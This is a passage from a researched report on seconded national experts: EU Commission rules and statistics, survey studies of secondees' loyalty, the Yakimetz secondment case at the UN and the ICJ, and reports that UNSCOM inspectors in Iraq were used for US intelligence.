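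The Unidad de Presencia de Españoles en las Instituciones UE reports that cost-free posts are becoming more common, particularly at the Commission. It warns that they could create imbalances between member states, because some can afford them more easily than others. An allowance of up to €78,000 a year makes lending an expert much more affordable for a poorer government, but cost-free posts come without one.

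### How many experts, and where they work

The number of experts at the Commission rose by 26 per cent between 2021 and 2025, from 895 to 1,125, while its total staff grew by 4 per cent. The main EU bodies use experts to very different degrees.

| EU body | Seconded national experts | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 1,125 | 32,134 | 3.5% |
| External Action Service, headquarters | 522 | 1,960 | 26.6% |
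| External Action Service, delegations abroad | 68 | 941 | 7.2% |
| Decentralized agencies and joint undertakings | 680 | 13,592 | 5.0% |
| Parliament | 36 | 10,760 | 0.3% |
| Council | 26 | 3,180 | 0.8% |
| All EU bodies except the two banks | 2,527 | 70,797 | 3.6% |

The counts date from different months, mostly in 2025. The two banks are the European Central Bank and the European Investment Bank.

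Seconded national experts make up an average of 3.5 per cent of Commission staff, but some departments depend on them much more. The European Court of Auditors found that they made up 10 per cent of staff in the department for migration and home affairs, 11 per cent in financial services and 12 per cent in taxation and customs. The Commission also used them to staff new departments quickly. At the start of 2023 they were about 10 per cent of staff at HERA, which prepares for health emergencies, and 19 per cent at the department for defence industry and space.

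According to the auditors, experts help the Commission cooperate with national administrations in sensitive fields and fill short-term gaps in knowledge. But they said these benefits depend on proper procedures for passing on knowledge before the expert leaves, and warned that a very high share of experts can put the continuity of the work at risk. C(2008) 6866 does not require any such handover, though it does require a report from national officials who come for a few months of training. This seems the wrong way round, since a policy expert may take home four years of knowledge.

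The Commission's financial services department shows why a department might rely on seconded experts. It lost 40 per cent of its staff between 2013 and 2019 but has since grown again, partly because of its work on sanctions against Russia. Across the main institutions, the number of authorized posts fell by 3.7 per cent from 2013 to 2023, while the institutions' tasks increased. Seconded experts do not occupy authorized posts, so a department can add staff without waiting for a new post.

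The decision obliges the Commission to seek a geographical balance among its experts and to correct any serious imbalance. Spain supplied 92 of the 1,125 experts in the official count, or 8.2 per cent, slightly below the 8.9 per cent that the Commission uses as a guide to Spain's fair share of staff. The imbalances among the Commission's own employees are much larger. Germans hold 6.8 per cent of those jobs, compared with a guide of 14.4 per cent, while Belgians hold 13.5 per cent, compared with a guide of 3.0 per cent.

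Secondment could help Germany narrow its gap, since an official who finds an EU career unattractive may still accept two years in Brussels with a job to return to. It will help less in countries whose ministries cannot spare staff. The Commission can turn down candidates from countries that already supply many experts, but it cannot make other governments send more.

### What an expert may do

Experts may only assist officials and temporary staff. They may not do middle or senior management work, even when standing in for an absent superior. They may attend outside meetings as part of a delegation led by an official or temporary staff member, or alone as observers. A director-general, who heads a department, may also send an expert alone with a specific mandate, after ruling out any potential conflict of interest and giving written instructions on the position to take. Even then, the expert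 may not negotiate for the Commission or commit it to anything. Only the Commission may approve the expert's work and sign the resulting documents.

A seconded expert on a government's payroll cannot bind the Commission but can write the first draft of a law, which often determines the options others consider. The campaigners' concern in 2013 was about the drafting of EU legislation. A supervisor can rewrite the text, but this takes time and knowledge of the subject, and the Commission may have borrowed the expert because nobody in the unit had that knowledge. Commission staff are also short of time. According to the auditors, their uncompensated overtime between 2019 and 2023 equalled the work of about 740 full-time employees a year.

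### Conflicts of interest

Before the secondment starts, the department must describe the intended duties to the expert and the employer. Both must confirm in writing that they know of no reason why the expert should not perform those duties. They must also report any later change that could cause a conflict. The department keeps the letters on file. If an expert or employer conceals a conflict, the Commission can point to a false statement and end the secondment.

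The weakness is that both parties who answer the question want the secondment to go ahead. The decision also does not specify whether a government's own stake in a policy counts as a conflict. Its explanation of what might impair an expert's independence refers to personal interests, particularly family and financial ones.

A government can have a direct stake in a seconded expert's work. In July, the European Commission (2026) advertised a post for a statistician at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, in a team that receives, checks and publishes accounts of government finances. An expert on loan from a national statistics office could end up checking figures that colleagues at home had compiled. A sensible manager would avoid this by giving the expert other countries to check, but the decision does not require it.

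The rules on money are firmer. Experts may not keep or acquire an interest in any firm that deals with the Commission or is subject to its authority, if the interest is large enough to impair their independence. They must declare their spouse's paid work. An expert who comes across a matter involving a personal interest must immediately tell the head of unit, who may give the file to someone else.

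The decision sets no threshold in euros and does not require experts to list their own shareholdings on arrival. It leaves them to judge whether an interest is worth declaring. This may be adequate for a civil servant with a few shares, but less so for an engineer paid partly in their employer's stock.

After leaving, experts still owe the EU a duty of loyalty and must act with integrity and discretion when they take on new duties or accept certain posts. The decision sets no waiting period before they join a company they used to deal with, and no penalty for breaching the duty. The Commission pays former experts neither a salary nor a pension, so it has little to withhold if they breach it.

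### The home employer's hold

The ban on outside instructions covers governments, companies and private persons. It prohibits the crudest form of influence, in which a ministry official phones the expert to say what to write. But a ministry that controls the expert's promotion and next job seldom needs to do this, because an expert who hopes to run a division at home in two years can work out what would please whoever decides on that appointment.

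The decision does little to reduce the pressure experts may feel to please their home employers. The employer must certify beforehand that it will maintain the expert's pay at its existing level, so it cannot punish an unwelcome draft with a pay cut. But unlike the US rules, the decision does not protect the expert's chances of promotion or address the quality of the job they will return to.

Experts may also have up to two days of special leave a year to visit their employer. The employer and the Commission correspond through the permanent representation, where the same government's diplomats negotiate EU laws.

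The employer can end a secondment at three months' notice without giving a reason, or immediately if its "essential interests" require it. The decision does not define that phrase. An expert may complain to the Commission about its decisions, except those that follow directly from a decision of the employer. The Court of Auditors recalls the principle that an independent administration relies on staff with stable jobs and protection against wrongful dismissal. Seconded experts may well have stable jobs with their employer, but not with the Commission.

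The Commission can dismiss an expert without notice if the expert or the employer breaks the rules. This is its main sanction, and a fairly mild one, because the expert goes home to the same salary. Any further punishment is up to the employer, which has little reason to punish an expert for favouring it.

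## What surveys found about the loyalties of the Commission's seconded experts

The Commission forbids its seconded experts to take instructions from home, but they may still favour the ministry they will return to, for the sake of their careers. They may instead come to see things as their Commission supervisor and colleagues from many countries do, because they work with them every day. Social scientists call this socialization. The political scientist Ernst Haas argued in 1958 that the longer and more intensely people took part in European institutions, the more their loyalty would shift to those institutions.

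Robert Cox, who studied international organizations, wrote in 1969 that secondment would tend to produce an "unmanageable cacophony" of officials loyal to their national civil services. Hardly anyone gathered data on the question until 2004, when Jarle Trondal, a Norwegian political scientist, began asking secondees about their loyalties.

### The Nordic and Dutch surveys

Trondal had no complete list of secondees, so he started with 125 names from the secondees' staff association and the secretariat of EFTA, a trade bloc that includes Norway and Iceland. Seventy-two people (58 per cent) replied, most of them Swedes and Norwegians.

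Semin Suvarierol and Caspar van den Berg then put the same questions to Dutch secondees, in a survey they describe in *The New Eurocrats* (2008). They contacted all 62 who were at the Commission at the time, and 46 answered (74 per cent). They also traced 51 of the 91 who had served between 2001 and 2005, and 44 of those answered (86 per cent). They interviewed 50 people across the three groups.

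Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol combined the survey results in *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008). Respondents rated their loyalty to a list of bodies and groups on a five-point scale. The table shows the percentage who rated their loyalty to each as fairly or very strong.

| Loyalty to | Nordic, on secondment | Dutch, on secondment | Dutch, after secondment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit where they now work | 84 | 98 | 90 |
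| Their Commission department | 84 | 96 | 48 |
| Their profession or field | 77 | 71 | 81 |
| The Commission as a whole | 69 | 70 | 42 |
| The EU as a whole | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Their ministry at home | no figure | 73 | 77 |
| Their home state or its administration | 9 | 33 | 72 |
| Their home government | 5 | 13 | 45 |

Experts on secondment were most loyal to their unit and department, and only weakly loyal to their home government. Trondal and colleagues conclude that secondees act mainly on departmental, professional and supranational cues, and much less on "intergovernmental" cues, meaning the wishes and interests of the home state. They attribute this to two things: the Commission divides its staff by subject, such as fisheries or taxation, and people can attend closely to only one organization at a time. Secondees therefore focus on their assigned work and the colleagues who share it.

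This conclusion depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. Nearly three-quarters of the seconded Dutch experts felt strongly loyal to their home ministry, slightly more than felt that way about the Commission as a whole. The article classes this as departmental loyalty, presumably because a fisheries expert may feel close to a fisheries ministry out of concern for fisheries policy rather than for the Netherlands. But loyalty to the home ministry is exactly what worries a host concerned about divided loyalty. The article also classes contacts with a home-country ministry covering the expert's own subject as departmental, and 51 per cent of the Dutch experts had such contacts at least weekly.

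The researchers also asked whether secondees in general act as independent experts or as representatives of their member states, a question that gives respondents less opportunity to flatter themselves. In the Nordic group, 74 per cent chose the expert end of the scale and 6 per cent the representative end, compared with 94 and 2 per cent of the Dutch on secondment. The Nordic group was more sceptical of secondees' independence even though its members felt less loyal to their own states and only 6 per cent had weekly contact with a home ministry in their field. They may have had other nationalities in mind. Some Scandinavians said that French secondees leaned more towards their government, and one claimed that the French government consulted them directly.

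### Bridge builders or bridgeheads

Suvarierol and van den Berg asked whether Dutch secondees were "bridge builders", who carry knowledge in both directions, or "bridgeheads", through whom a government can push its interests inside the Commission. They found some of each. Just over half of those on secondment drew on their Dutch network every week, and as many sent written information home every month. In interviews, 63 per cent of current secondees said people at home used them fairly often as a help desk for EU matters, a role they described in terms ranging from "antenna" to "infiltrator".

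The Commission also gained from these contacts. Permanent officials would ask a Dutch secondee early on whether the Netherlands was likely to welcome a proposal. But a secondee could also warn the Dutch government of the Commission's plans in time for it to look for allies, draft amendments or prepare what one interviewee called "sabotage strategies". A single conversation could do both, so the two labels are better for describing how a contact was used than for classifying secondees.

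The Dutch secondees said they received no direct instructions from their government. Some thought instructions were unnecessary because they already had the habit of "thinking as a Dutchman". They drafted rules based on what they had learned at home about what makes a rule workable. Their superiors could change the drafts but rarely altered their general spirit much. A government can exploit this by choosing where to place its people. One secondee from the agriculture ministry worked on plant and animal health rules that restrict trade, and thought it very important for an exporting country to have someone in that position.

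Suvarierol and van den Berg regard this as a legitimate exchange that the Dutch state did not exploit enough. They were studying how Dutch officials operate in Europe, and someone from a country with few secondees might be more concerned about it.

The career prediction assumes that the home employer monitors its secondees, but often it did not. Many secondees described its attitude as "Out of sight, out of mind". One recalled that his boss from The Hague had visited the department where he worked without stopping by his office. The Swedish government admitted that it had no overall strategy for its secondees, while a Swedish agency reported in 2001 that the British Cabinet Office closely coordinated British secondees. Secondees who never hear from their ministry can easily feel independent of it, but that does not show how they would respond if it called every week.

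### After the posting

Loyalty to the Commission seems to fade quickly after a secondment ends. Among Dutch experts, 70 per cent of those on secondment felt strongly loyal to it, compared with 42 per cent of those who had left. For loyalty to the home government, the figures were 13 and 45 per cent. Trondal and colleagues conclude that the posting has almost no lasting effect on loyalty to the Commission, though a broader attachment to the EU survives.

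These figures compare different people, however, and nobody tracked the same secondees after they returned home. The survey asked about loyalty in the respondent's current job, and two-thirds of the former secondees now worked in the Dutch public sector. One would expect ministry officials to feel loyal to their ministry. The researchers found former secondees through referrals from other former secondees, which probably made those who had stayed in government easier to reach. Many respondents may also have felt attached to the EU before they went to Brussels.

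The secondees' later careers also bear on their loyalty. Of 43 former secondees, 27 still worked for the organization that had lent them. 57 per cent held the same rank as before they left, and 29 per cent had risen by one rank. Suvarierol and van den Berg had no comparable group of officials who had stayed at home, so they could not tell whether secondment had slowed anyone's career. But secondees knew how their predecessors had fared, and they had little reason to expect that pleasing officials in The Hague would help their careers.

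The agriculture ministry, which planned its secondees' careers more consistently, had kept seven of its eight, while the other lenders had kept 20 of 35. Suvarierol and van den Berg recommend such planning to help lenders benefit from what their secondees have learned. It looks less attractive to the host, because a secondee with a good job waiting at home has more to lose by annoying the people keeping it open.

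### The survey of 2011

In the largest study, which covered every nationality, Trondal, Zuzana Murdoch and Benny Geys sent a web questionnaire to all 1,098 seconded national experts at the Commission between January and April 2011. *Representative Bureaucracy and the Role of Expertise in Politics* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) reports 667 responses, just over 60 per cent. Many people skipped questions, so the analyses use 400 to 450 respondents, or about two in five secondees. The respondents were spread across the Commission's departments in much the same way as secondees in general, which is reassuring, but people with divided loyalties could still have been the ones who skipped the awkward questions.

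Two pairs of questions measured loyalty. The first pair asked how far respondents felt they acted as a representative of the Commission, and of their country's government, in their daily work. The second asked how much emphasis they put on the best interests of the Commission, and of their home country, when putting forward a proposal. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the country score from the Commission score. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015) report in *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* that secondees leaned towards the Commission on both measures.

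The difference between two scores does not show how high each one is. An expert who puts great emphasis on the Commission's interests and considerable emphasis on the home country's will be counted as leaning towards the Commission. So will an expert who gives the home country's interests no weight, although only the second is doing what the rules require.

The survey gave only weak support to the career prediction, as secondees who expected to return home differed little from the rest. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys call the secondees "relatively independent from member state influence" in the fuller journal article, *On Trojan horses*. Career calculations still played some part. Using the same survey, Murdoch and Geys (2011) found in *Instrumental calculation, cognitive role-playing, or both* that weighing costs and benefits and growing into a role often shaped the same person's behaviour at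 the same time. The mix depended on the secondees' education, how new they were and how long they had previously been embedded in an institution.

### What strengthens or weakens loyalty to the host

The Commission's treatment of secondees affected their loyalties more than the prospect of going home did. Trondal and colleagues found that secondees who felt treated like permanent staff acted more in line with the Commission's expectations than those who felt set apart. The influence could also run the other way, since a head of unit is likely to give more trust and better files to a secondee who already seems committed. If equal treatment does build loyalty, the Commission has to weigh each restriction on what secondees may do against the loyalty it could lose by reminding them that they are outsiders.

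In the Nordic survey, secondees who had been at the Commission longer were somewhat more likely to have become favourable to European integration, with a correlation of about 0.33. But 52 per cent said their view had not changed, and most had been favourable before they arrived.

Surveys that reach secondees only after they arrive cannot show how much of their loyalty to the Commission developed there and how much they already had. Trondal (2005), in *Is the European Commission a hothouse for supranationalism*, found no robust evidence that secondees brought their European outlook with them. Three years later, he and his co-authors were more cautious, noting that secondees generally have contacts at the Commission before they join it and that many have asked to spend a few years in Brussels. Interviewing secondees before they leave home and again during the posting could separate the two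 effects.

Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, in *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials* (2016), found that loyalties also varied by home country. Secondees from countries that prefer national to European powers were more likely to see themselves as their government's representatives. Those from federal states reported weaker attachment to their country and to the Commission. The researchers suspect that these secondees' first loyalty is to a region, such as a German Land, but could not confirm this with their data.

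### Loyalty under strain

These surveys mostly covered secondees doing routine work in ordinary years. In *Legitimacy Crises and the Temporal Dynamics of Bureaucratic Representation*, Murdoch, Connolly and colleagues studied secondees during the European debt crisis, which set member states against one another and damaged the Commission's standing. They measured how closely secondees' opinions on European cooperation matched public opinion in their home countries. The correlation was 0.12 among 369 secondees in 2011 and 0.22 among 96 in 2014. In departments that dealt with taxation, budgets and social policy, it rose from 0.14 to 0.47, but the later figure is based on only 16 people.

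The authors read this as a sign that the crisis drew secondees back towards their home countries, but the evidence for that is thin. By their own calculation, a rise at least as large as the overall one would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The two surveys also used different questions. In 2011 secondees recalled whether they had thought EU cooperation advantageous before they joined the Commission, while in 2014 they said which level of government should decide various policies, which is much closer to what pollsters had asked the public. This change in wording alone could explain the better match in 2014.

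Permanent officials' views also shifted slightly. Between 2008 and 2014, officials from countries in severe recession moved 0.56 points on an eleven-point scale towards favouring a bigger economic role for government, compared with 0.38 points for those from other countries. If this reflects the influence of their home countries, an organization would not avoid that influence by refusing seconded staff.

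According to interviews in the same study, member states had become choosier about whom they lent and where. Some ministries approached preferred candidates themselves, set up offices to coordinate secondments, and concentrated on posts that mattered to their own policies. One head of unit at the Commission said that secondees needed closer supervision because of potential conflicts of interest. In 2014 another interviewee in the Commission spoke of secondees "whose loyalty is questionable to say the least". If member states now pay more attention to secondments, surveys from 2004 or 2011 may overstate how independent today's secondees are.

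The Commission did not rely on its seconded experts' loyalty when the stakes were high. None of the 11 seconded experts on its task force for Greece, which helped the country carry out the reforms attached to its bailouts, came from southern Europe. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the Commission ended early or declined to extend the secondments of several British officials who worked on trade and financial services. A spokesperson said this was about people "working for – and paid by – Her Majesty's Government", not British nationals as such. The Commission reviewed the contracts of its own British staff case by case.

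### Feeling loyal and acting impartially

All the loyalty scores come from what secondees said about themselves or their colleagues. Secondees had agreed to serve only the Commission, so saying they served anyone else meant admitting to a breach. Trondal and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have understated their role as national representatives.

Even an honest answer may not reveal much about conduct. A former Dutch secondee told interviewers that he had to be neutral and could not favour his own country. He sometimes had to assess documents from his home department, and he was always critical of them because he knew this would improve their chances. "I really saved my department at home from making big blunders," he said. He offered this as proof of his independence, but a rival applicant's ministry might have objected to his assessing those documents at all. Another secondee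 described himself as an independent expert and added that his head of unit at the Commission had used him to leak information to his Dutch organization.

The surveys support only the claim that most secondees identify with the unit they work in and do not think of themselves as their government's agents. Nobody has yet compared what secondees write when their home state has much to gain with what they write when it has nothing at stake. Such a study would need early drafts and the names of their writers, which the Commission may be unwilling to give.

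### Beyond the EU

Research on secondees in other organizations is scarce. Murdoch and colleagues name the UN and the African Union among the bodies where their findings still need testing. They also cite a 2019 study of the central bank governors who sit at the European Central Bank. The governors had largely agreed before the debt crisis, but during its first years their views came to match their countries' economic traditions. Governors are only loosely comparable to secondees because they are far more senior and run national institutions.

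Conditions at the Commission also make it easier for secondees to be loyal to it. Member states accept a common body of law and a court that enforces it, and they expect to keep bargaining with each other for decades. A Dutch official who puts the Commission first seldom does the Netherlands serious harm, and several interviewees said they had no trouble serving both. Between rival powers, a secondee who kept the host's secrets might be withholding information that the secondee's own government considered vital to its security. None of these surveys measured loyalty under such pressure. The closest case is Brexit, where the Commission moved people off sensitive work before their loyalty could be tested.

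The surveys provide even less information about people on loan from companies. The Commission did take some secondees from the private sector, but the researchers do not report their answers separately. Even in these samples, drawn mainly from public bodies, 37 per cent of the Dutch secondees felt strongly loyal to business and industry, compared with 8 per cent of the Nordic group. Company engineers probably come to identify with their daily colleagues as much as tax inspectors do. But the Dutch secondees were independent partly because their ministries forgot about them, and a company whose product was under review would have a strong reason to stay in touch.

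## Government control of seconded staff: Soviet officials at the UN and weapons inspectors in Iraq

The Dutch ministries that lent people to the Commission often lost track of them. The Soviet government controlled the people it lent to the UN much more closely, through its power over their careers. It chose them, had a say in how long they stayed and expected them back. In Iraq in the 1990s, governments lent weapons experts to a UN inspection commission, and the United States gathered intelligence through what people could see, hear and install while they worked for the UN.

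### The Soviet contingent in New York

Secondment was part of the UN's design from the start. The UN's preparatory commission provided for fixed-term appointments in 1945, and the General Assembly adopted the practice in February 1946, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Many Ways the U.N. Serves the USSR*. Secondments lasted five years on average. The Soviet Union seconded all of its nationals who worked at the UN, while other governments seconded only some of theirs.

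A Cold War press article, *'Master Spy' Gives Newsletter at U.N. a New Slant on Events*, counted 427 Soviet nationals in the Secretariat, nine in ten of them in professional posts, compared with 110 diplomats at the Soviet Mission to the UN. The Soviet staff lived in one compound and, according to people in the Secretariat, mostly kept to themselves. At the time, the United States restricted travel by Soviet diplomats but not by Soviet UN staff, which made a Secretariat job useful cover for a spy.

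Soviet officials at the UN held UN contracts and drew UN salaries, and Article 100 of the Charter forbade them to take instructions from Moscow. The Soviet government could still control them without paying them, because it nominated the candidates, the UN asked for its consent before extending their contracts, and it controlled nearly every job they could return to in the state-run Soviet economy.

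Arkady Shevchenko, a UN under-secretary-general who defected to the United States in 1978, described the daily routine in his memoir. According to *Spying at the U.N*, a newspaper article about the book, he often attended the morning briefing at the Soviet Mission, where he received explicit instructions on how to do his UN job. Some Secretariat officials feared that the publicity would damage the reputation of the international civil service, while others thought the idea of such a service had already lost much of its meaning.

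In May 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee estimated that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers, and said that all the Soviet staff had to help the KGB when it asked. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* quotes these findings in arguing for tighter restrictions. All these accounts come from Moscow's opponents, including a defector with a book to sell, so they cannot establish how many of the 427 were spies. The evidence that Moscow managed its nationals' UN careers is stronger, because judges examined one of those careers in detail.

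### Vladimir Yakimetz asks to stay

Vladimir Yakimetz worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974 and returned in 1977, when the Soviet Mission recommended him for a post in the Russian translation service. The UN offered him a five-year appointment "on secondment from the USSR Government". His letter of appointment did not mention the secondment and listed "None" under "Special Conditions". The International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1987) describes what followed.

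In 1981 Yakimetz moved to an office that planned UN programmes. In 1982 its head discussed a two-year extension with the Soviet Mission, but the Mission's diplomats said it was easier "for technical reasons" to propose one year at a time. The UN asked for one year and Moscow agreed. The new letter of appointment did mention the secondment, and Yakimetz signed it without comment.

Around the same time, the Soviet authorities were considering replacing Yakimetz and had already selected his successor. Someone suggested that he go to Moscow early in 1983 to help train the successor, but the UN refused him leave. On 8 February 1983 the head of his office told Yakimetz he wanted to keep him after his contract ended in December. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States. On 10 February he resigned from all his Soviet positions and assured the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de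 Cuéllar, that he would continue to meet his obligations to the UN.

Pérez de Cuéllar put Yakimetz on special leave with full pay from 1 March, and ten days later barred him from UN premises. Yakimetz said he kept working on his assignments outside the building, and the Secretary-General's lawyers repeated this account in their written statement to the International Court of Justice. When his office moved to rented rooms across the street that summer, he was able to rejoin it. The UN promoted him in June.

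On 8 November the head of Yakimetz's office praised his work and said he would recommend another extension. Two weeks later the personnel department, on instructions from the Secretary-General's office, told Yakimetz that his contract would end on 26 December. The head of his office found it "extraordinary" that nobody had consulted him.

UN officials gave conflicting explanations. In a letter of 21 December, the head of personnel told Yakimetz that, unlike most staff with a similar record, he was on secondment from his national civil service and so could not expect a renewal "without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned". On 4 January Emilio de Olivares, an aide to the Secretary-General, told the *New York Times*, "We didn't extend it because we can't." He said the Soviets had refused. A UN spokesman said the same day that if Yakimetz applied for a job, even his old one,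 he would receive every consideration. Yakimetz applied five days later but said he got no acknowledgement.

### Judgement No. 333

Yakimetz took his case to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard disputes between the organization and its staff. He relied on a General Assembly resolution of December 1982, under which staff with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts must receive "every reasonable consideration for a career appointment". The Tribunal ruled against him in June 1984. The International Court of Justice's case file, *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1990), includes the Tribunal's judgement.

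The Tribunal first had to decide whether Yakimetz was on secondment. He argued that his tie to the Soviet foreign ministry was "nominal rather than real", although he had formally resigned from a position there. The Tribunal found that the UN, the Soviet government and Yakimetz had all treated the appointment as a secondment. There was little paperwork, but the UN typically recorded a secondment with no more than a note on the letter of appointment. The Tribunal then applied a rule from its earlier cases that a secondment is an agreement between the lender, the host and the secondee, and that all three must consent to any change, including an extension.

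That rule blocked a longer loan, but it did not necessarily prevent the UN from hiring Yakimetz afterwards. The Secretary-General's lawyers conceded before the Tribunal that he had the authority to do so. The parties still disputed whether he had genuinely considered it or had ruled it out because he thought Soviet consent was essential. The Tribunal inferred from the letter of 21 December that he had given the matter reasonable consideration. It criticized him for not saying so earlier and more plainly, but decided that this had not harmed Yakimetz.

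Two of the Tribunal's members disagreed about what the letter meant and what the law required. Endre Ustor, its president, thought that the UN could not convert a secondment into any other appointment without the lending government's consent, so Yakimetz was not even eligible. Arnold Kean, a vice-president, thought that the official who wrote the letter had wrongly assumed that someone with no expectation of renewal could not receive a career appointment either. Kean thought the UN had illegally denied Yakimetz the consideration he was due.

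The Tribunal also recalled a "widely held belief" that officials who broke their ties with their own country no longer met the conditions for UN employment. Yakimetz protested in the International Court of Justice's *Written Comments* that the majority appeared to hold it against him that he had refused to obey his government's orders about his UN job. If so, the Tribunal was penalizing him for the independence that Article 100 requires.

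### What the International Court of Justice decided

A committee of member states decided whether such cases could go further. It voted 16 to 9 to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, with the United States in favour and the Soviet Union against. The committee asked first whether the Tribunal had failed to address whether there was a legal bar to employing Yakimetz again, and second whether it had made an error of law concerning the Charter. In May 1987 the Court unanimously answered no to the first question, and answered no to the second by 11 votes to 3.

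The United States asked the Court to clarify what secondment means, because international organizations were using it more and more. It argued that an organization that borrows someone does not implicitly promise to refuse that person a job afterwards. The Court did not define the term, noting that the committee had not asked it to.

According to the United Nations summary of the opinion, the Court concluded on the first question that the Tribunal had decided, "though by implication", that no absolute legal bar existed. The Court did not itself rule that a secondee may stay without the lender's consent. The American judge, Schwebel (1987), in *Application for Review*, approved of that restraint. He voted with the others on this question because he thought the Tribunal had considered the point, but stressed that this did not mean it had reached the right result. He dissented on the second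 question.

The Court also refused to decide for itself whether Yakimetz had received reasonable consideration. It noted that the Tribunal had accepted the Secretary-General's word without asking when or how he had considered the matter. The Tribunal could have taken his officials' remarks as evidence that the lack of Soviet consent had mattered more than he admitted. But the Court said that even if the Tribunal had misjudged this, it had not made an error of law about the Charter. The judges traced the "widely held belief" about national ties to the opinions of some delegates in 1953, which the General Assembly had never put into a resolution.

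A secondee in Yakimetz's position could therefore ask for a new job, and the host organization could give him one, but he had no right to it. His government could prevent this without doing anything improper. Nobody produced evidence that Moscow had pressed the Secretary-General to drop Yakimetz. Moscow only had to withhold its consent to a longer secondment, and the Secretary-General could then decline to offer him another job without explaining the decision in much detail.

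Patricio Ruedas, the UN's head of administration, wrote to the *New York Times* that staff on loan from any government, not just the Soviet one, go back when the loan ends unless the lender agrees otherwise. The UN had a respectable reason for this rule, since governments would presumably lend fewer good people if the host could keep them. But the rule affected officials differently. An American official on transfer has a right to his old job, which protects his career, and may resign if he prefers to do something else. Yakimetz was obliged to go back and could avoid it only by seeking asylum, so secondment gave the Soviet government control over his career.

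### Why the inspectors in Iraq were on loan

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. The UN employed hardly anyone who knew how to dismantle a chemical warhead or recognize a disguised biological weapons plant, so several governments lent UNSCOM their own experts and went on paying them. UNSCOM's first chemical weapons team entered Iraq in June 1991, about two months after the Council's decision.

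The commission needed information from governments as much as people. Its success had always depended on intelligence such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992). RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reports that more than 40 countries were helping the commission by early 1999, but that experts from industrial countries with advanced weapons dominated its work. The same few governments could supply both the specialists and the satellite pictures.

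Under this arrangement, UNSCOM had by the end of 1998 supervised the destruction of 48 operational missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Its biologists also noticed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. An inspector without experience in the field could easily have taken the import records for ordinary medical purchases. Iraq then admitted in 1995, after four years of denying it, that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

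### The spying reports of 1999

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed the country. On 6 January 1999, two American newspapers reported that US intelligence had been using the commission. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), in the *Boston Globe*, reported that American agents working under UN cover had listened to the secret communications of the elite units that protected President Saddam Hussein and had tried to track his movements. The *Washington Post* reported that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had obtained what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped with the eavesdropping. That story, quoted in *Don't lose heart, Kofi Annan* (Duodu, 1999), relied on people it called Annan's confidants. Annan's spokesman rejected their description of Annan's views (*Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on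 UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, United Nations, 1999).

Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied or helped others to do so. But *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors. They called it a by-product of the search for weapons, and denied that the United States and UNSCOM had worked together to eavesdrop as part of an effort to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other officials told the *New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams, according to a passage reproduced in Solomon's *War and forgetfulness a bloody media game*.

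By 8 January the *Washington Post* had reported that the United States had intermittently monitored coded radio traffic among those closest to Saddam Hussein for nearly three years. Klevnas reposted the article in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* and drew attention to its defence that the interception was supposedly within the UN mandate and any benefit to Washington was extra.

This defence had some basis. Inspectors believed that the security forces guarding Saddam Hussein were also hiding his weapons, so recordings of those forces' conversations might reveal both where they had moved a crate of documents and where Saddam was. UNSCOM could not collect the first kind of information without the second, and it depended on a government that wanted both.

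An operation reported on 2 March was harder to defend. American technicians who installed and ran monitoring equipment for UNSCOM had allegedly hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM did not know about this operation, unlike the radio monitoring, and its purpose had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but maintained that it had acted only to help UNSCOM break through Iraq's concealment. He would not discuss whether the United States had kept UNSCOM uninformed.

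Butler's denial could thus be sincere even if the March report was accurate. Scott Ritter, an American who had been one of UNSCOM's chief inspectors, publicly contradicted Butler. He accused the United States of placing spies on the teams and expanded on the charge in a book, *Endgame*, according to IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999), which appeared shortly before the book.

The allegations call for different remedies. Hiring the technicians on UN contracts and screening them properly might have made it harder to hide antennas in the equipment. But it would have done little about the radio monitoring, because a government supplied the technology and learned what the monitoring revealed. An organization that borrows both people and equipment from an intelligence service needs rules about who receives the information, regardless of who pays the staff.

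### The damage to the commission

Iraq had long accused inspectors of spying, partly because they remained on their own governments' payrolls, as the *Boston Globe* recalled in 2002 in a passage quoted by the media critics at FAIR. Iraq had a motive to discredit the people looking for its weapons, and it had obstructed them from the start. The 1999 reports showed that the accusation was at least partly true, which made the obstruction easier to excuse.

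Arms Control Today judged that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, which complaints of American interference had already damaged in 1998. The reports came after the inspectors' withdrawal and the bombing, so they did not cause the inspectors to leave, but they made it much harder to send the same commission back. Iraq refused to readmit UNSCOM, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999.

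### What Resolution 1284 changed

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Council created it through Resolution 1284, which the United States had helped to soften in response to French and Russian concerns. The Washington Institute notes that France, Russia and China still abstained.

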